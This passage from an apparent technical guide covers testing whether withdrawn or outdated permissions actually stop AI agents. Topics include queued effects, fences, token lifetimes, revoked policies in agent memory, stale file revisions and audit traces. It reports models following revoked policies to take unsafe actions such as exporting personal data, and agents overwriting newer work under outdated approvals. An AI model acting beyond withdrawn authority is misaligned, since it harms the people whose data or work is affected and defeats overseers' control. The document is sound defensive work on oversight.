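A cancellation acknowledgement is weak evidence that work has stopped. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another, both define cancellation as a request that the other side tries to honour. Zhu and Wang consider this reasonable because remote work may already have passed a point of no return. Cancellation can also fail within a single agent framework, as it did when tools kept running on worker threads.

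Checking more queues may not help. The company could find its outgoing queue empty because a message has just left, while the provider finds its incoming queue empty because the message has not arrived. Both reports are correct, but the message can still have an effect when it arrives.

### A message and a reservation that outlast the permission

An effect can still follow even when all four observations are true. Zhu and Wang show this with a queued message and a reservation, and a variation on the email agent can illustrate it. Suppose the budget file is too large for email, so the company sends it through an outside file-transfer provider under the same rule about grants. The agent uploads the file and presents its token, and the provider returns a reservation number. A remote worker, which also handles other employees' transfers, later confirms the reservation, and the provider releases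 the file to the auditor.

1. At 10:00 the agent makes the reservation and puts a message with its number in the local queue.
2. At 10:01 the message moves to the remote worker's queue.
3. At 10:02 the employee withdraws the grant, and the agent's task service acknowledges a cancellation.
4. At 10:03 the authorisation server revokes the token and the agent's process exits. The local queue is empty.
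5. At 10:05 the remote worker reads the message and confirms the reservation. The auditor receives the file.

Revoking the token did not stop the transfer because the provider checked it at 10:00, when it made the reservation, and not at 10:05, when it released the file. Shutting down the remote worker would have stopped the transfer, but it would also have stopped every transfer that other employees had properly approved. The company needs the grant to be checked when the file is released.

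### A revocation test, step by step

A tester can recreate this situation by holding an effect in a queue during the withdrawal. For the email agent, the test has six steps:

1. Start the work. One employee issues a grant to send the budget file to the auditor. A second employee issues a separate grant to send a contract to a lawyer. The same mail worker will handle both emails.
2. Delegate part of it. The agent passes the budget email to a sub-agent that has its own token.
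3. Queue the effect. The tester pauses the mail worker, lets both emails enter the queue and confirms that they are there.
4. Revoke. The first employee withdraws the grant for the budget file. The tester records the time and collects any acknowledgements.
5. Release the queue.
6. Watch the commit point. Test servers stand in for those of the auditor and the lawyer. The budget email must not arrive, and the enforcement point must give the withdrawn grant as its reason. The contract must arrive.

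If the employee withdrew the grant before the email entered the queue, the test would show only that the system refuses new requests. Zhu and Wang therefore make their test worker confirm that it has scheduled the effect before they intervene. Their test also fails if the effect arrives before the worker acknowledges the cancellation, since an early effect can't show whether an acknowledged cancellation prevents the effect.

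The tester also needs a positive test, which is a run without step 4 in which both emails should arrive. The tester has to observe every run for at least the longest delay before a retry or scheduled job.

The tester can also restart the enforcement point between steps 4 and 5 to check whether it stores the withdrawal persistently or only in memory. Asking the sub-agent to submit the email again shows whether its own token still works after the employee withdraws the grant. Another variation is to slow down the auditor's test server, so that the employee can withdraw the grant after the enforcement point has approved the email but before the server accepts it.

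The result of that last variation depends on where the company places the commit point. The email rule places it when the auditor's server accepts the message, so a message that arrives after the withdrawal is a breach. Zhu and Wang place it earlier, at the last decision after which the effect needs no further authorisation, and treat delivery as part of the same event. Their definition is easier to enforce because the company doesn't control the auditor's server. A company that prefers it should change the written rule so that its tests match its policy.

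### Three measures

A pass or a failure doesn't show how quickly revocation took effect or what else it stopped. The measures below use a fence, the position in an enforcement point's own log after which it refuses everything that depends on the withdrawn permission. Let *r* be the time of withdrawal, *f* the fence, and *E* the set of accepted effects that depend on the withdrawn permission.

- Revocation delay: the time from *r* to the last accepted effect in *E*, or zero if none came after *r*.
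- Effects after the fence: the number of effects in *E* that the enforcement point accepted after *f*. It should be zero.
- Independent work wrongly stopped: the share of tasks with a sufficient permission of their own that stopped anyway.

Suppose an employee withdraws a grant for five transfers at 10:02:00, and the fence is in place at 10:02:04. One transfer goes through at 10:02:03, and the enforcement point refuses the other four. The delay between the withdrawal and the last transfer is three seconds, and no transfer went through after the fence was in place. If one of 20 tasks under other grants also stopped, the third measure is 5 per cent.

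The first two measures reveal different faults. A long delay with no effects after the fence means that the withdrawal was slow to reach the enforcement point, while any effect after the fence means that the fence is defective. If an enforcement point has no fence, the second measure is undefined and should not be reported as zero.

The delay is also harder to measure than the number of effects after the fence. Measuring it means comparing times from two machines whose clocks may differ, while counting effects requires only the order of entries in one log. A delay of zero is informative only if effects were waiting at the time of withdrawal, so the tester should vary when the withdrawal happens and report the longest delay.

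For the third measure, the test needs tasks that involve more than one permission. If either of two grants is enough for a transfer, the transfer should still be able to continue after one is withdrawn. If a payment needs approval from two managers, withdrawing one approval should stop it. A system that only checks whether some valid permission remains would handle the transfer correctly but wrongly allow the payment.

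### Cutting off new authority and fencing old work

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for withdrawing a permission from work spread across several providers. They call the source of authority, such as an employee's grant, a "root" and number each version of it.

1. The root cut. A central ledger marks the current version as retired, after which nobody can issue or delegate new authority from it. The ledger also fixes the list of services to check and of messages already sent under that version.
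2. The provider fences. Each provider records a fence in its own log and from then on refuses effects that rest on the retired version.
3. The reports. Each provider signs a statement of what it accepted before the fence, what is still open and which messages it sent or received.
4. The comparison. A verifier matches every message sent with exactly one ending: a listed service accepted it, a fence refused it or it expired.

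Work that has another sufficient permission can continue, but only after the system has checked that permission and recorded the switch. Otherwise, a shared worker could keep using the revoked permission while appearing to act under a valid one.

The protocol allows an effect to occur between the root cut and a provider's fence if the provider issues a receipt showing that it accepted the effect before the fence. A withdrawal can therefore succeed under the protocol and still break the email rule, which allows no interval. To satisfy the email rule, the enforcement point would have to check the current grant at the moment of each effect.

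The verifier reaches one of three outcomes. "Quiescent" means the evidence accounts for everything on the list and no later effect can use the retired permission. "Not-Quiescent" means the verifier has found something specific, such as an open task or an unmatched message. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. These outcomes correspond respectively to supported, contradicted and undecidable for the claim that the withdrawal is complete. A timeout never changes "Not-Quiescent" or "Indeterminate" to "Quiescent".

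The executable tests compare what happened to an effect that the worker had already scheduled:

| Intervention | Runs | What happened to the late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and root cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, root cut and fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| Root cut and fence, followed by a restart | 1 | Refused |
| Root cut and fence, with a process that had read the ledger before the cut | 1 | Refused |

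There were few runs, but this matters little because the decisions are deterministic. The first three rows have the same order of events and differ only in the intervention, which is good evidence that the fence caused the refusals. The root cut alone failed because it prevents new delegation, and the effect could occur without any new delegation.

These runs belong to a suite of 17 cases, all of which had the expected outcome. A separately written checker examined the recorded traces and reached the same result in all 17. Zhu and Wang then altered traces in 44 ways, for example by moving a message send to after the cut, and recalculated the digests so that a mismatch would not reveal the changes. The checker rejected all 44. This is a demanding test of the checker, but the same people designed the protocol, the cases and the checker, and could have made the same mistake in all three.

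The suite also did not contact any MCP, A2A or other outside service. The worker was a real process, but the effects were inert records in a local ledger. The results support the design but don't show whether any existing provider offers the necessary fences. The general guarantee comes from a proof, which assumes, among other things, that the list of services is complete.

### Providers that reveal too little

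Some providers offer no way to list outstanding work, block it or confirm that it has expired. Zhu and Wang call such an endpoint opaque and prove that it can never support a verdict of "Quiescent". A provider with no work left under the withdrawn permission looks the same to the company today as one holding a delayed task that will produce an effect tomorrow. Any verification method must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and "Quiescent" would be wrong in the second.

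More acknowledgements from the same provider don't help, because it could send them in either situation. Waiting helps only if the provider enforces an expiry time. A company can avoid the problem by controlling the last step itself. In the file-transfer example, it could run the worker that confirms reservations and make that worker check the grant, as long as the provider releases nothing without a confirmation.

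### Stops that were issued, delivered and applied

Records can also mislead when a withdrawal has to reach several enforcement points. Logs often use one word, such as "stopped", for several steps, and evidence of one step does not establish the next. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026), an Internet-Draft, separates these steps: someone decides on the stop, a component issues it, an enforcement point receives it and then applies or refuses it, and an observer may see the result.

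Suppose the company sends a stop to the enforcement points for email and for file transfers. Only the first replies:

| Enforcement point | Issued | Delivered | Applied | Result observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Yes | Confirmed | Reported as applied | Unknown |
| File transfer | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unknown | Unknown |

The company can report that it issued the stop to both enforcement points and that one reported applying it. It can't report that the agent has stopped. It also can't report that the stop never reached the second enforcement point, because the reply may have been lost or delayed. An acknowledgement from a message broker in between would show only that the broker has the instruction.

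Abak requires a separate result for each enforcement point and distinguishes four results after delivery: applied, refused, no effect and unknown. The verifier must set the list of expected enforcement points before reading the replies. Otherwise the verifier could leave out a point that never replied and mistake the remaining replies for a complete set. A full set of replies covers only the listed points, so it doesn't rule out a bypass.

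The draft also includes a test case for work in progress. One operation enters the provider's system before a freeze, and a second tries to enter afterwards. The enforcement point refuses the second, but the outcome of the first stays unknown until the provider supplies evidence. If the first operation had passed only a local check and had not yet entered the provider's system, the freeze could still have stopped it.

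The draft doesn't define a message format, and the only implementations it lists are partial ones by Abak. A company can still adopt the draft's distinctions by adding a separate field for each step to its existing logs.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

Tokens add another delay. Many services use OAuth 2.0, a standard in which an authorisation server issues an access token for calling a service and often a refresh token for obtaining new access tokens. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, specify that a revoked token becomes invalid immediately, but acknowledge that the revocation may reach some servers later than others.

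The delay before revocation takes effect depends on the kind of access token. Some tokens are only references, which the service must check with the authorisation server at each use, so the server can invalidate them immediately. Others are self-contained, and the service can check them locally. A self-contained token keeps working until it expires unless the service is notified of the revocation in some other way. Revoking a refresh token may also leave existing access tokens valid, because the standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but not access tokens.

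Short-lived access tokens limit how long an agent can keep acting after its access is revoked. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) defines a short-lived token as one that lasts no more than 60 minutes, though its definition covers only tokens for connecting to a notification service. Tokens for other services can have similar lifetimes. Microsoft states that access tokens for Azure DevOps, its software development service, generally last an hour, so the service may take that long to react to a deleted account. An agent that sends an email every ten seconds could send 360 more in that time.

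Notifying other services when a session is revoked can shorten the wait, and the *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), or CAEP, defines a message for this. The interoperability profile allows a sender to push these messages or a receiver to collect them, and collection is the default if the receiver doesn't choose. Collection can add as much as one polling interval to the delay, and the profile doesn't set a maximum interval.

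CAEP messages can help to measure the delay because they may contain both the time of revocation and the time the sender issued the message. The two are 168 seconds apart in the specification's example. That figure is only illustrative, and it excludes the time the receiver needs to get the message and act on it.

Microsoft aims for a near real-time response with its version of this mechanism, but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Because it relies on notifications, it also lets tokens last longer. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026), tokens in these sessions can be valid for up to 28 hours, compared with the normal 60 to 90 minutes. Revocation is therefore usually faster, but if a notification never arrives and nothing else triggers a new check, the token could keep working for more than a day.

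| Arrangement | Delay after revocation |
|---|---|
| Service asks the authorisation server at each use | Close to zero, apart from propagation between servers |
| Self-contained token of 60 minutes, no notification | Up to 60 minutes |
| Microsoft's notification, working normally | Near real time, with delays of up to 15 minutes |
| Microsoft's notification, message lost | Potentially up to 28 hours |

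These figures apply only to effects that require a token check. The reservation in the earlier example would have remained in place after the token expired, whatever the token's lifetime.

A tester should measure how long revocation takes by continuing to use the revoked token, because the authorisation server's response doesn't reliably show that the token was revoked. Lodderstedt and colleagues specify the same success code for a revoked token and for one that was never valid, so a script that submits a mistyped token also receives that code. The tester should keep sending requests after the first refusal, since another server may still accept the token. A separate run with the notification channel blocked shows how long the token keeps working when a revocation message is lost.

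### Revoked policies in an agent's memory

An agent can also keep following a policy that the organisation has replaced. Many agents store facts in a memory system and retrieve them in later tasks. Some of these systems keep an outdated fact and mark it as invalid. This preserves the history, but it revokes the fact only if something acts on the mark.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. Each of its nine scenarios had a revoked text that permitted a harmful action and a current policy that prohibited it. In one, the revoked text allowed exporting personal data to outside vendors. Nine language models then answered an ordinary question using whatever the memory returned, with ten trials for each combination of scenario and model.

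Revocation failed in three ways:

- The system never recorded it. When Shen and colleagues supplied the change as ordinary text, cognee, langmem and mem0 stored both policies without marking the old one.
- The system recorded it but hid the mark. Zep returned revoked facts without their status, so an application could not filter them out.
- The system recorded and showed it but did not act on it. Graphiti returned revoked facts by default, and mem0 did so when Shen and colleagues switched off its filter.

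They wrote the policies directly into Graphiti and mem0 with the correct marks, then measured the consequences with mem0's filter off. Both systems returned the revoked policy in all 81 combinations of scenario and model, and ranked it above its replacement each time. The models chose the unsafe action in 44.2 per cent of trials with Graphiti and 42.1 per cent with mem0. With mem0's filter on, as it is by default, the models chose the unsafe action in none of the trials.

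Shen and colleagues suggest that the revoked policies ranked higher because their wording was more absolute. The models received only the text of the two policies, with no indication of which was current. Their rates of unsafe action ranged from 15 to 60 per cent, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Newer models may have different rates, but they would also have no indication of which policy was current.

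| Defence | Unsafe actions in 1,620 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to ignore superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Check of the chosen action, with the revoked texts supplied | 18.1% |
| Filter on the memory's own marks | 0% |
| Guard between agent and memory | 0% |

The guard, a program that Shen and colleagues developed, first removes facts that the memory has marked as revoked. It then looks for pairs of contradictory facts and withholds the older one, or keeps both if it can't tell which is older. The zero in the table is weak evidence that the second step works, because the marks alone were enough to produce that result.

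Results without reliable marks are more informative. When the change arrived as ordinary text, the guard only reduced unsafe actions with Zep from 364 to 315 of 810, and caught 4 of 14 revoked facts. With mem0 there were none in either configuration. Across all the configurations, the guard withheld 22 of 132 current facts, and agents using cognee and Graphiti did slightly worse with the guard than without it. The guard can therefore make up for some missing marks, but a memory system that records revocation and filters on it is much more dependable.

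No enforcement point checked the models' choices in these trials. With one in place, the email agent might still remember an old policy that auditors may receive any file and ask to send a forbidden email, but the enforcement point would check for a grant. A revoked policy does the most harm where the agent's own reading of the rules is the only control. Prohibitions in the prompt were not a reliable substitute for an enforcement point. Models still chose the unsafe action in 12.9 per cent of trials with such a prohibition, compared with 81 per cent in scenarios without one, although the two groups of scenarios also differed in other ways.

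A revoked policy can also survive in records that the agent writes itself. In an experiment on Graphiti, Shen and colleagues took runs in which an agent had followed the revoked policy and stored its decision as a new record. The filter removed the old policy but not the decision, which had no mark, and the next agent chose the unsafe action in 71.6 per cent of runs. The figure was 7.5 per cent when the decision went through Graphiti's normal process for storing text, which discarded most of these records. A test of memory revocation should therefore let an agent act on a policy and record its decision, then revoke the policy and give a new agent a related task with the filter on.

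## Testing stale state and outdated approvals

An approval can become outdated even if nobody withdraws it. For example, an employee might approve sending a budget file to an auditor on Monday, and a colleague might overwrite the file with salary data on Tuesday. The approval is still active and names the right recipient and file, so a system that passes every revocation test could still send the auditor the salary data.

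To prevent this, the email rule needs another condition. Let rev(*g*) be the revision of the file that the employee approved, and rev(*e*) the revision attached to the email. The rule becomes

issued(*g*) < commit(*e*) < ended(*g*) and rev(*e*) = rev(*g*).

The revision can be a counter that goes up each time someone saves the file, or a digest of its contents.

Released products have accepted outdated approvals. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 security advisories in which an approval or operator policy led to a lasting effect outside its scope. In five, the approval still worked after something like a script, configuration entry or policy had changed.

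### Time of check and time of use

Security engineers call it a time-of-check to time-of-use gap when a system checks a fact and the fact changes before the system acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to agents and labels 66 realistic tasks by whether a later tool call depends on something an earlier call read staying the same. A tester can label an organisation's own workflows the same way, and each pair of calls with this dependency then needs a test. Approvals tend to widen the gap because the action waits for a person.

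Databases have long handled the problem with optimistic concurrency control, which H. T. Kung and John Robinson described in 1981. Every item has a revision number, which a program records when it reads the item. The program then works without locking anyone else out. When it tries to write, the database rejects the write if the number has changed. According to *S-Bus* (2026), web servers have offered the same check since 1999 through the If-Match request header. *S-Bus* extends the check to other items the agent has read.

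In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), an agent whose file edit fails the check receives the current content and a list of changes so that it can plan again. An action that requires approval needs a new approval after a refusal. If the email agent just retried with the new revision number, it would be using Monday's approval for Tuesday's file. One test case in *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) checks that the original action stays blocked and that a later approval triggers a fresh check.

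### Why revocation tests miss outdated approvals

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, use "consumer" for a component that reads data or carries out an action. Consumer-time validity means that the data or permission must still be valid when the consumer relies on it. For permissions, they state two invariants:

- Withdrawal: Revoke(*p*, *s*, *v*) ≺ TryAdmit(θ) ⇒ ¬NewAccept(θ)
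- Revision: Stale(θ, κ) ≺ TryAdmit(θ) ⇒ ¬NewAccept(θ)

Here θ is a grant, which records the user or agent *p*, the session *s*, the permission version *v* and the revision κ of the target, among other things. The symbol ≺ means "happens before". TryAdmit(θ) is an attempt to use the grant, and NewAccept(θ) means that the dispatcher, which runs approved tool calls, accepts it. The dispatcher must not accept a grant after someone has revoked the permission (the withdrawal invariant) or after the target has a newer revision than the approved one (the revision invariant).

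An example with two sessions of a coding agent shows the difference. Both sessions work on a file that is at revision 7.

1. Session 1 reads revision 7 and queues a change to the file for approval.
2. Session 2 obtains approval for a different change and saves it, which creates revision 8.
3. The approval system releases Session 1's grant, which nobody has revoked.
4. The dispatcher finds that the user, file path, operation and permission version are all valid. It writes Session 1's text over revision 8, and Session 2's change disappears.

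A dispatcher that enforced the revision invariant would compare 7 with 8 at step 4 and refuse.

A dispatcher that enforces only the withdrawal invariant passes every cancellation test because it looks up the permission and finds it revoked. A concurrent-revision test revokes nothing, so the lookup correctly finds a valid permission and the dispatcher accepts the outdated grant every time. More cancellation tests would never reveal this fault.

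The dispatcher also has to compare the revisions and write the file as one indivisible step. Otherwise Session 2 could save revision 8 just after the dispatcher confirmed the file was still at revision 7.

### What the overwrite experiments found

Zhang and colleagues used live models and real tools to test this on the approval system of DSH, a research prototype from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Three of the eight episodes they ran failed during setup. In the only episode where DSH released an unrevoked grant after the file had changed, it overwrote the newer version. This shows that the fault can occur, but one case is too few to estimate how often.

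They then compared a dispatcher that ignores revisions with one that checks them, using 300 scripted cases:

| State of the grant | Cases | Writes applied, revision ignored | Writes applied, revision checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting: the file has changed since approval | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Current: the file has not changed | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Re-authorised: someone approved the new revision | 100 | 100 | 100 |

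The current and re-authorised grants test for over-blocking. Both dispatchers are deterministic, so the 160 refusals are much weaker evidence than 160 independent results would be. Seven replays of archived runs showed the same pattern. After a concurrent write, the dispatcher that ignored revisions undid the newer change in all seven, while the other blocked the attempt each time.

An expiry time is a poor substitute for comparing revisions. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a short limit rejects approvals that a person considered carefully, while a long one lets quick edits through. Age is also an unreliable sign that an approval is out of date. *Approved Too Late* (2026) studied systems that adjust themselves while running, subject to a language model's approval. After the same delay, the share of verdicts that had changed ranged from 5.3 to 48.4 per cent, depending on the environment.

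### Stale data behind a tool call

Data that a model reads can also be invalid, which may lead an agent to propose the wrong action. Programs that serve language models save time by storing intermediate results for text they have already processed. If two customers' requests begin with the same instructions and tool descriptions, the second request can reuse the stored results.

Zhang and colleagues interrupted the loading of such results in vLLM, an open-source serving program, with the LMCache add-on. The load for one customer, ALPHA, stopped after 128 of 256 tokens (units of text), but the index still listed all 256. A request from another customer, BETA, then reused the whole range, including the 128 positions that the load never wrote. In all ten runs, BETA's model generated a correctly formatted tool call that named ALPHA as the customer. After a repair, all ten calls named BETA.

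The experiment recorded the calls without executing them, so it shows that the fault can produce a wrong target, but not that it causes an unauthorised write. A service that compared the customer named in the call with the one logged in would have refused the call. None of ALPHA's private data appeared in BETA's output.

A proposed community patch for vLLM fixed only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues wrote seven fault cases, each with a condition that the server should meet afterwards. The unpatched version met none of the conditions, the version with the community patch met two, and the version with their own repair met all seven. The community patch handled loads that failed while the request was still active. It missed three cases in which the server had suspended the request, and two in which a late failure report affected an unrelated request that had since received the same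 memory. Every version also passed seven cases without a fault.

These tests used a simulated loader, and some of the faults may not be reachable with a real one. The score of two out of seven is good evidence that the patch was incomplete, but the repair's score of seven out of seven is weaker evidence that it works, because the same people wrote the repair and the test conditions. The patch's developers closed it in November 2026 without merging, so it never became an official fix.

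### Why matching output is a poor test oracle

Comparing the model's output after a fault with the output of a clean run can miss the reuse of invalid data, or suggest it when none occurred. In ten runs with a partial repair, the output matched a clean run even though the server had reused 128 unwritten positions. In 20 others, the output differed although the server had reused only valid data, because a separate fault had disturbed the position from which the model continued. Output can also differ without any fault. In one such run, processing several requests together changed the rounding of the arithmetic, and the output diverged at the 30th token although the stored data was identical.

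The oracle therefore has to examine the condition itself. For stored results, it should check whether the load had finished writing every position that this request used. For a file, it should compare the approved revision with the revision at the moment of the write. File-write tests should also give the two sessions different text, because otherwise the final file looks the same whether or not the dispatcher refused the outdated write.

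Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that reads recorded events and decides whether the conditions held. It agreed with the reference verdicts in all 42 scenarios, which shows that it applies the specified rules to the records correctly. The agreement doesn't show that the records are accurate, because the program and the reference both read the same ones. If the recording software had logged an unwritten block as written, both would have treated the block as written. Checking the records requires looking at the memory, which Zhang and colleagues did for only some runs.

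### Approvals that a business case has outgrown

In business processes, the facts behind an approval are often spread across several records. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI insurance agent that is allowed to approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which needs a senior employee's approval.

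Their design separates the approval, which is a recorded decision by a person or an authorised agent, from an allowance, which is the controller's permission to act on it. The controller works as follows:

1. When it grants an allowance, it stores every fact and rule version that the decision used, such as the amount, the $5,000 limit and the approver's authority.
2. New events go into a log that nobody can alter. If an event changes one of the stored inputs, the allowance lapses and the controller decides again.
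3. Just before the payment, the component that holds the payment credentials checks that the allowance is still current. No new event may enter the log between this check and the payment instruction.

A lapsed allowance stays lapsed even if the estimate returns to $4,800, because the change remains in the log.

Simply checking the amount at payment would also have caught the $7,200. The stored inputs matter more when there is no fixed limit. In another of the paper's examples, a senior underwriter approves insuring a property after considering three exceptions to the guidelines, and an inspector then reports a fourth. A control that checks only for a senior approval would miss the change, but the controller can use the stored inputs to detect that the approval covered only three of the four exceptions.

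Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases, with 43 proposed actions, through this controller and through a version that checks each proposal only once:

| Measure | Checked once | Checked again after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated approvals found, of 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Actions held before dispatch | 0 | 14 |
| Effects compensated afterwards | 0 | 1 |
| Clean cases held unnecessarily, of 15 | 0 | 1 |
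| Proposals escalated to a person, of 43 | 5 | 14 |

The zero in the first row is built into the comparison, because the simpler version never rechecks a case. Bhadane and colleagues also wrote the cases, the rules and the expected results. They acknowledge that a policy engine that re-evaluates each request at dispatch could detect many of the same changes, but they did not test one. The replay is therefore evidence that the controller follows its specification, but not that it outperforms other controls or works in a real company.

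Checking at dispatch can't catch every change. In the one compensated effect, the case changed after the controller had correctly released the action but before the outside system completed it. The controller also can't react to a revised estimate that is still in someone's inbox, because it uses only information that has reached the log. A tester should therefore measure how long a change takes to reach the controller, as well as whether the controller reacts.

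Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison for financial agents in *Context Is Not Authority*. They took eight permissions that were valid when issued and changed a fact that each one depended on. The check at the time of use rejected all eight. A version that checked permissions only when issuing them approved 61 of the 587 cases that the full version rejected. The cases were also constructed, and the full version's own rules define which approvals count as wrong.

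### A paired test for staleness and over-blocking

To test for stale approvals, the tester changes one fact the approval is bound to, after approval but before dispatch, and the system should refuse the action. In a second run, the tester changes an irrelevant fact instead, and the action should proceed. The grant has to stay active throughout both runs so that expiry or revocation can't cause a refusal.

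For the email agent, the tester pauses the mail worker after the approval, makes the change and releases the worker:

| Change after approval | Expected outcome |
|---|---|
| None | The approved file arrives |
| A colleague replaces the contents of the budget file | Nothing arrives. Reason: file has changed since approval |
| A colleague edits the canteen menu in the same folder | The approved file arrives |
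| The budget file changes and an employee approves the new version | The new version arrives |
| The budget file changes and then returns to its approved contents | Depends on the rule: a counter refuses, a digest allows |

The tester should repeat the second case for every other fact that the approval binds, changing one fact at a time. Some of these facts lie outside the approved object. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), for example, someone approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor. The invoice hasn't changed, but the old approval must no longer authorise the payment.

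The test should include several pending actions. In *NAQD Env* (2026), a benchmark for selectively withdrawing planned actions, an update that invalidates one action should leave unrelated ones eligible. If replacing the budget file also stopped an approved email with a contract, the control would be over-blocking.

Another run should make the change after the control's check but before the action takes effect. Zheng, Long and colleagues did this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), using a PostgreSQL database and 16 kinds of infrastructure operation. When they forced a change at that point, a program that read and checked the record, then wrote in a separate step, made unsafe writes in 45.5 per cent of trials, the same rate as writing without any check. Controls that combined the check with the write made no unsafe writes under the benchmark's declared conditions.

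The email agent has such a gap if the enforcement point computes the file's digest and the mail tool then opens the file again, because a colleague could save a new version in between. The company can close the gap by having the mail tool send the copy that the enforcement point checked.

The tester should also find out where the control gets the approved revision number. In one of Zheng and colleagues' comparisons, the control used the number the model wrote in its request, and 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe writes. Sometimes the model wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and that number happened to match the new revision. When the surrounding software supplied the number from its own record of the read, there were no unsafe writes. The models were small, and larger ones may copy numbers more reliably, but a manipulated model could supply any number. A test can submit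 a request that pairs the current revision number with a grant for the old revision. The control should refuse the request.

### Choosing which facts an approval binds

A control can pass all these tests and still miss a change to a fact that nobody thought to bind. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) studies this problem in software deployment. A reviewer approves a workflow file, but the workflow reads other files that determine what it does. In one demonstration, an edit to another file gave the deployed system permission to write to a storage bucket. The approved file was unchanged, so a check of its digest passed.

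Hossen calls a binding sound if it covers every repository file that the run is configured to read, and exact if it covers those files and nothing else. The history of 20 public repositories shows the practical effects of different bindings. Of its 5,251 commits (recorded sets of changes), 542 changed at least one file that the run reads, and 296 of those 542 left the approved file untouched.

| What the approval binds | Commits that end the approval | Relevant commits missed |
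|---|---|---|
| The approved file only | 246 | 296 |
| Every file the run reads | 542 | 0, if the list is complete |
| The whole repository | 5,251 | 0 |

Binding an approval to every file the run reads requires a new approval after about one commit in ten, while binding it to the whole repository requires one after every commit, even a spelling correction in the documentation. Whole-repository binding is reasonable for a single deployment that runs exactly the approved snapshot, but useless for an approval that should last for weeks. The proportions don't apply to software projects in general, because Hossen chose repositories in which the workflow depends on other files.

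Listing the files that an approval should cover is harder than computing their digests. Hossen asked two coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, to record these files. Their lists included all the required files in 59 of 62 runs. Two of the other three runs concerned a deployment with Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from configuration files, and the agents' lists included none of the deployment's files. Nothing in those records revealed the omission. Hossen recommends that the enforcement point compute the digests itself and not rely on the agent for the list. It could instead use the inputs that the deployment tool records, or a list kept in the repository.

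An approval can also be tied to a condition instead of a revision. Suppose an agent is about to publish a data snapshot that has passed validation. If someone adds an audit note, the record's revision changes but the snapshot is still valid. Zheng and colleagues tested three controls on 1,600 harmless changes of this general kind. A control that reacted to any change in the system blocked the action every time, and one that compared the record's revision blocked it in 80 per cent of cases. A control that checked the stated safety conditions never blocked it. All three controls prevented every write that was unsafe under the stated conditions, but the condition check missed all five further hazards that those conditions did not cover.

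Conditions are therefore better when people can list everything that matters, such as a payment limit and the vendor's status. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, He and Yu (2026) describe an approval that allows a server to be shut down only if the system confirms immediately beforehand that the server has no traffic. When a person has approved exact contents, as with the budget file, a digest is safer because any edit could matter. One approval can use both conditions and a digest. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) applies the same principle to an agent's whole view of the system, which may be old as long as each fact that governs the action is still current.

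Bhadane and colleagues tested what happens when an approval is tied to too much of a case, using five cases that each had 10 to 20 irrelevant events after an approval. A controller that treated every change to the case as relevant made 74 new decisions and cancelled five approvals unnecessarily. The controller that tracked only declared inputs made no new decisions and cancelled no approvals unnecessarily. Both controllers found all 15 outdated approvals in the main set, but the people who wrote those cases also declared the inputs, and in a real company someone may forget to declare one.

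Unnecessary refusals also create more approval requests for people to click through, so an organisation should record how often harmless changes block an action, as well as how often harmful changes fail to block one. To look for missing bindings, a tester can list every file, record and setting that an approved action reads, change each in turn and note which changes don't block the action. Someone who knows the process then has to decide whether any of those changes should have required a new approval.

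## Audit traces: what records can prove about past actions

Tests show how a control responds to requests that somebody prepared. A verifier who wants to know whether it worked on the emails an agent sent last month has to inspect traces, the records that the agent and the systems around it made at the time. Traces may contain violations that no tester thought of. How much a trace can prove depends mainly on its source, because an agent's own log may omit the actions that broke the rules.

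### Fixing the claim before reading the records

Suppose a firm states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't check this sentence as it stands. It doesn't give a period, and it leaves open whether one approval can cover several emails or whether a click in a chat window counts. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable only when someone has specified four things:

- the policy and its version
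- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict.

Zhao adapts these four requirements from assurance engagements, in which an accountant checks that suitable criteria and evidence exist before accepting the work. The auditor should settle all four before opening a log. Otherwise, an auditor who finds an email with no matching grant may be tempted to count the click in the chat window as approval. Listing who writes each record also shows early whether all the records come from the party under audit.

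The auditor then reconciles the agent's log with the mail gateway's delivery log in both directions. Some emails may have left the company but be missing from the agent's log. Others may appear in the agent's log even though the gateway never delivered them. Checking only the agent's entries against the gateway's log would miss the first group, which is usually more worrying.

An entry in *L* ∖ *G* may have an innocent explanation, such as a tool call that failed. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examined 45 real sessions in which coding agents requested 3,548 file changes. Forty of these (1.1 per cent) never succeeded. A log that recorded only the start of each tool call would show them as completed changes, so a log needs a separate entry for each call's outcome.

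### One claim and five states of evidence

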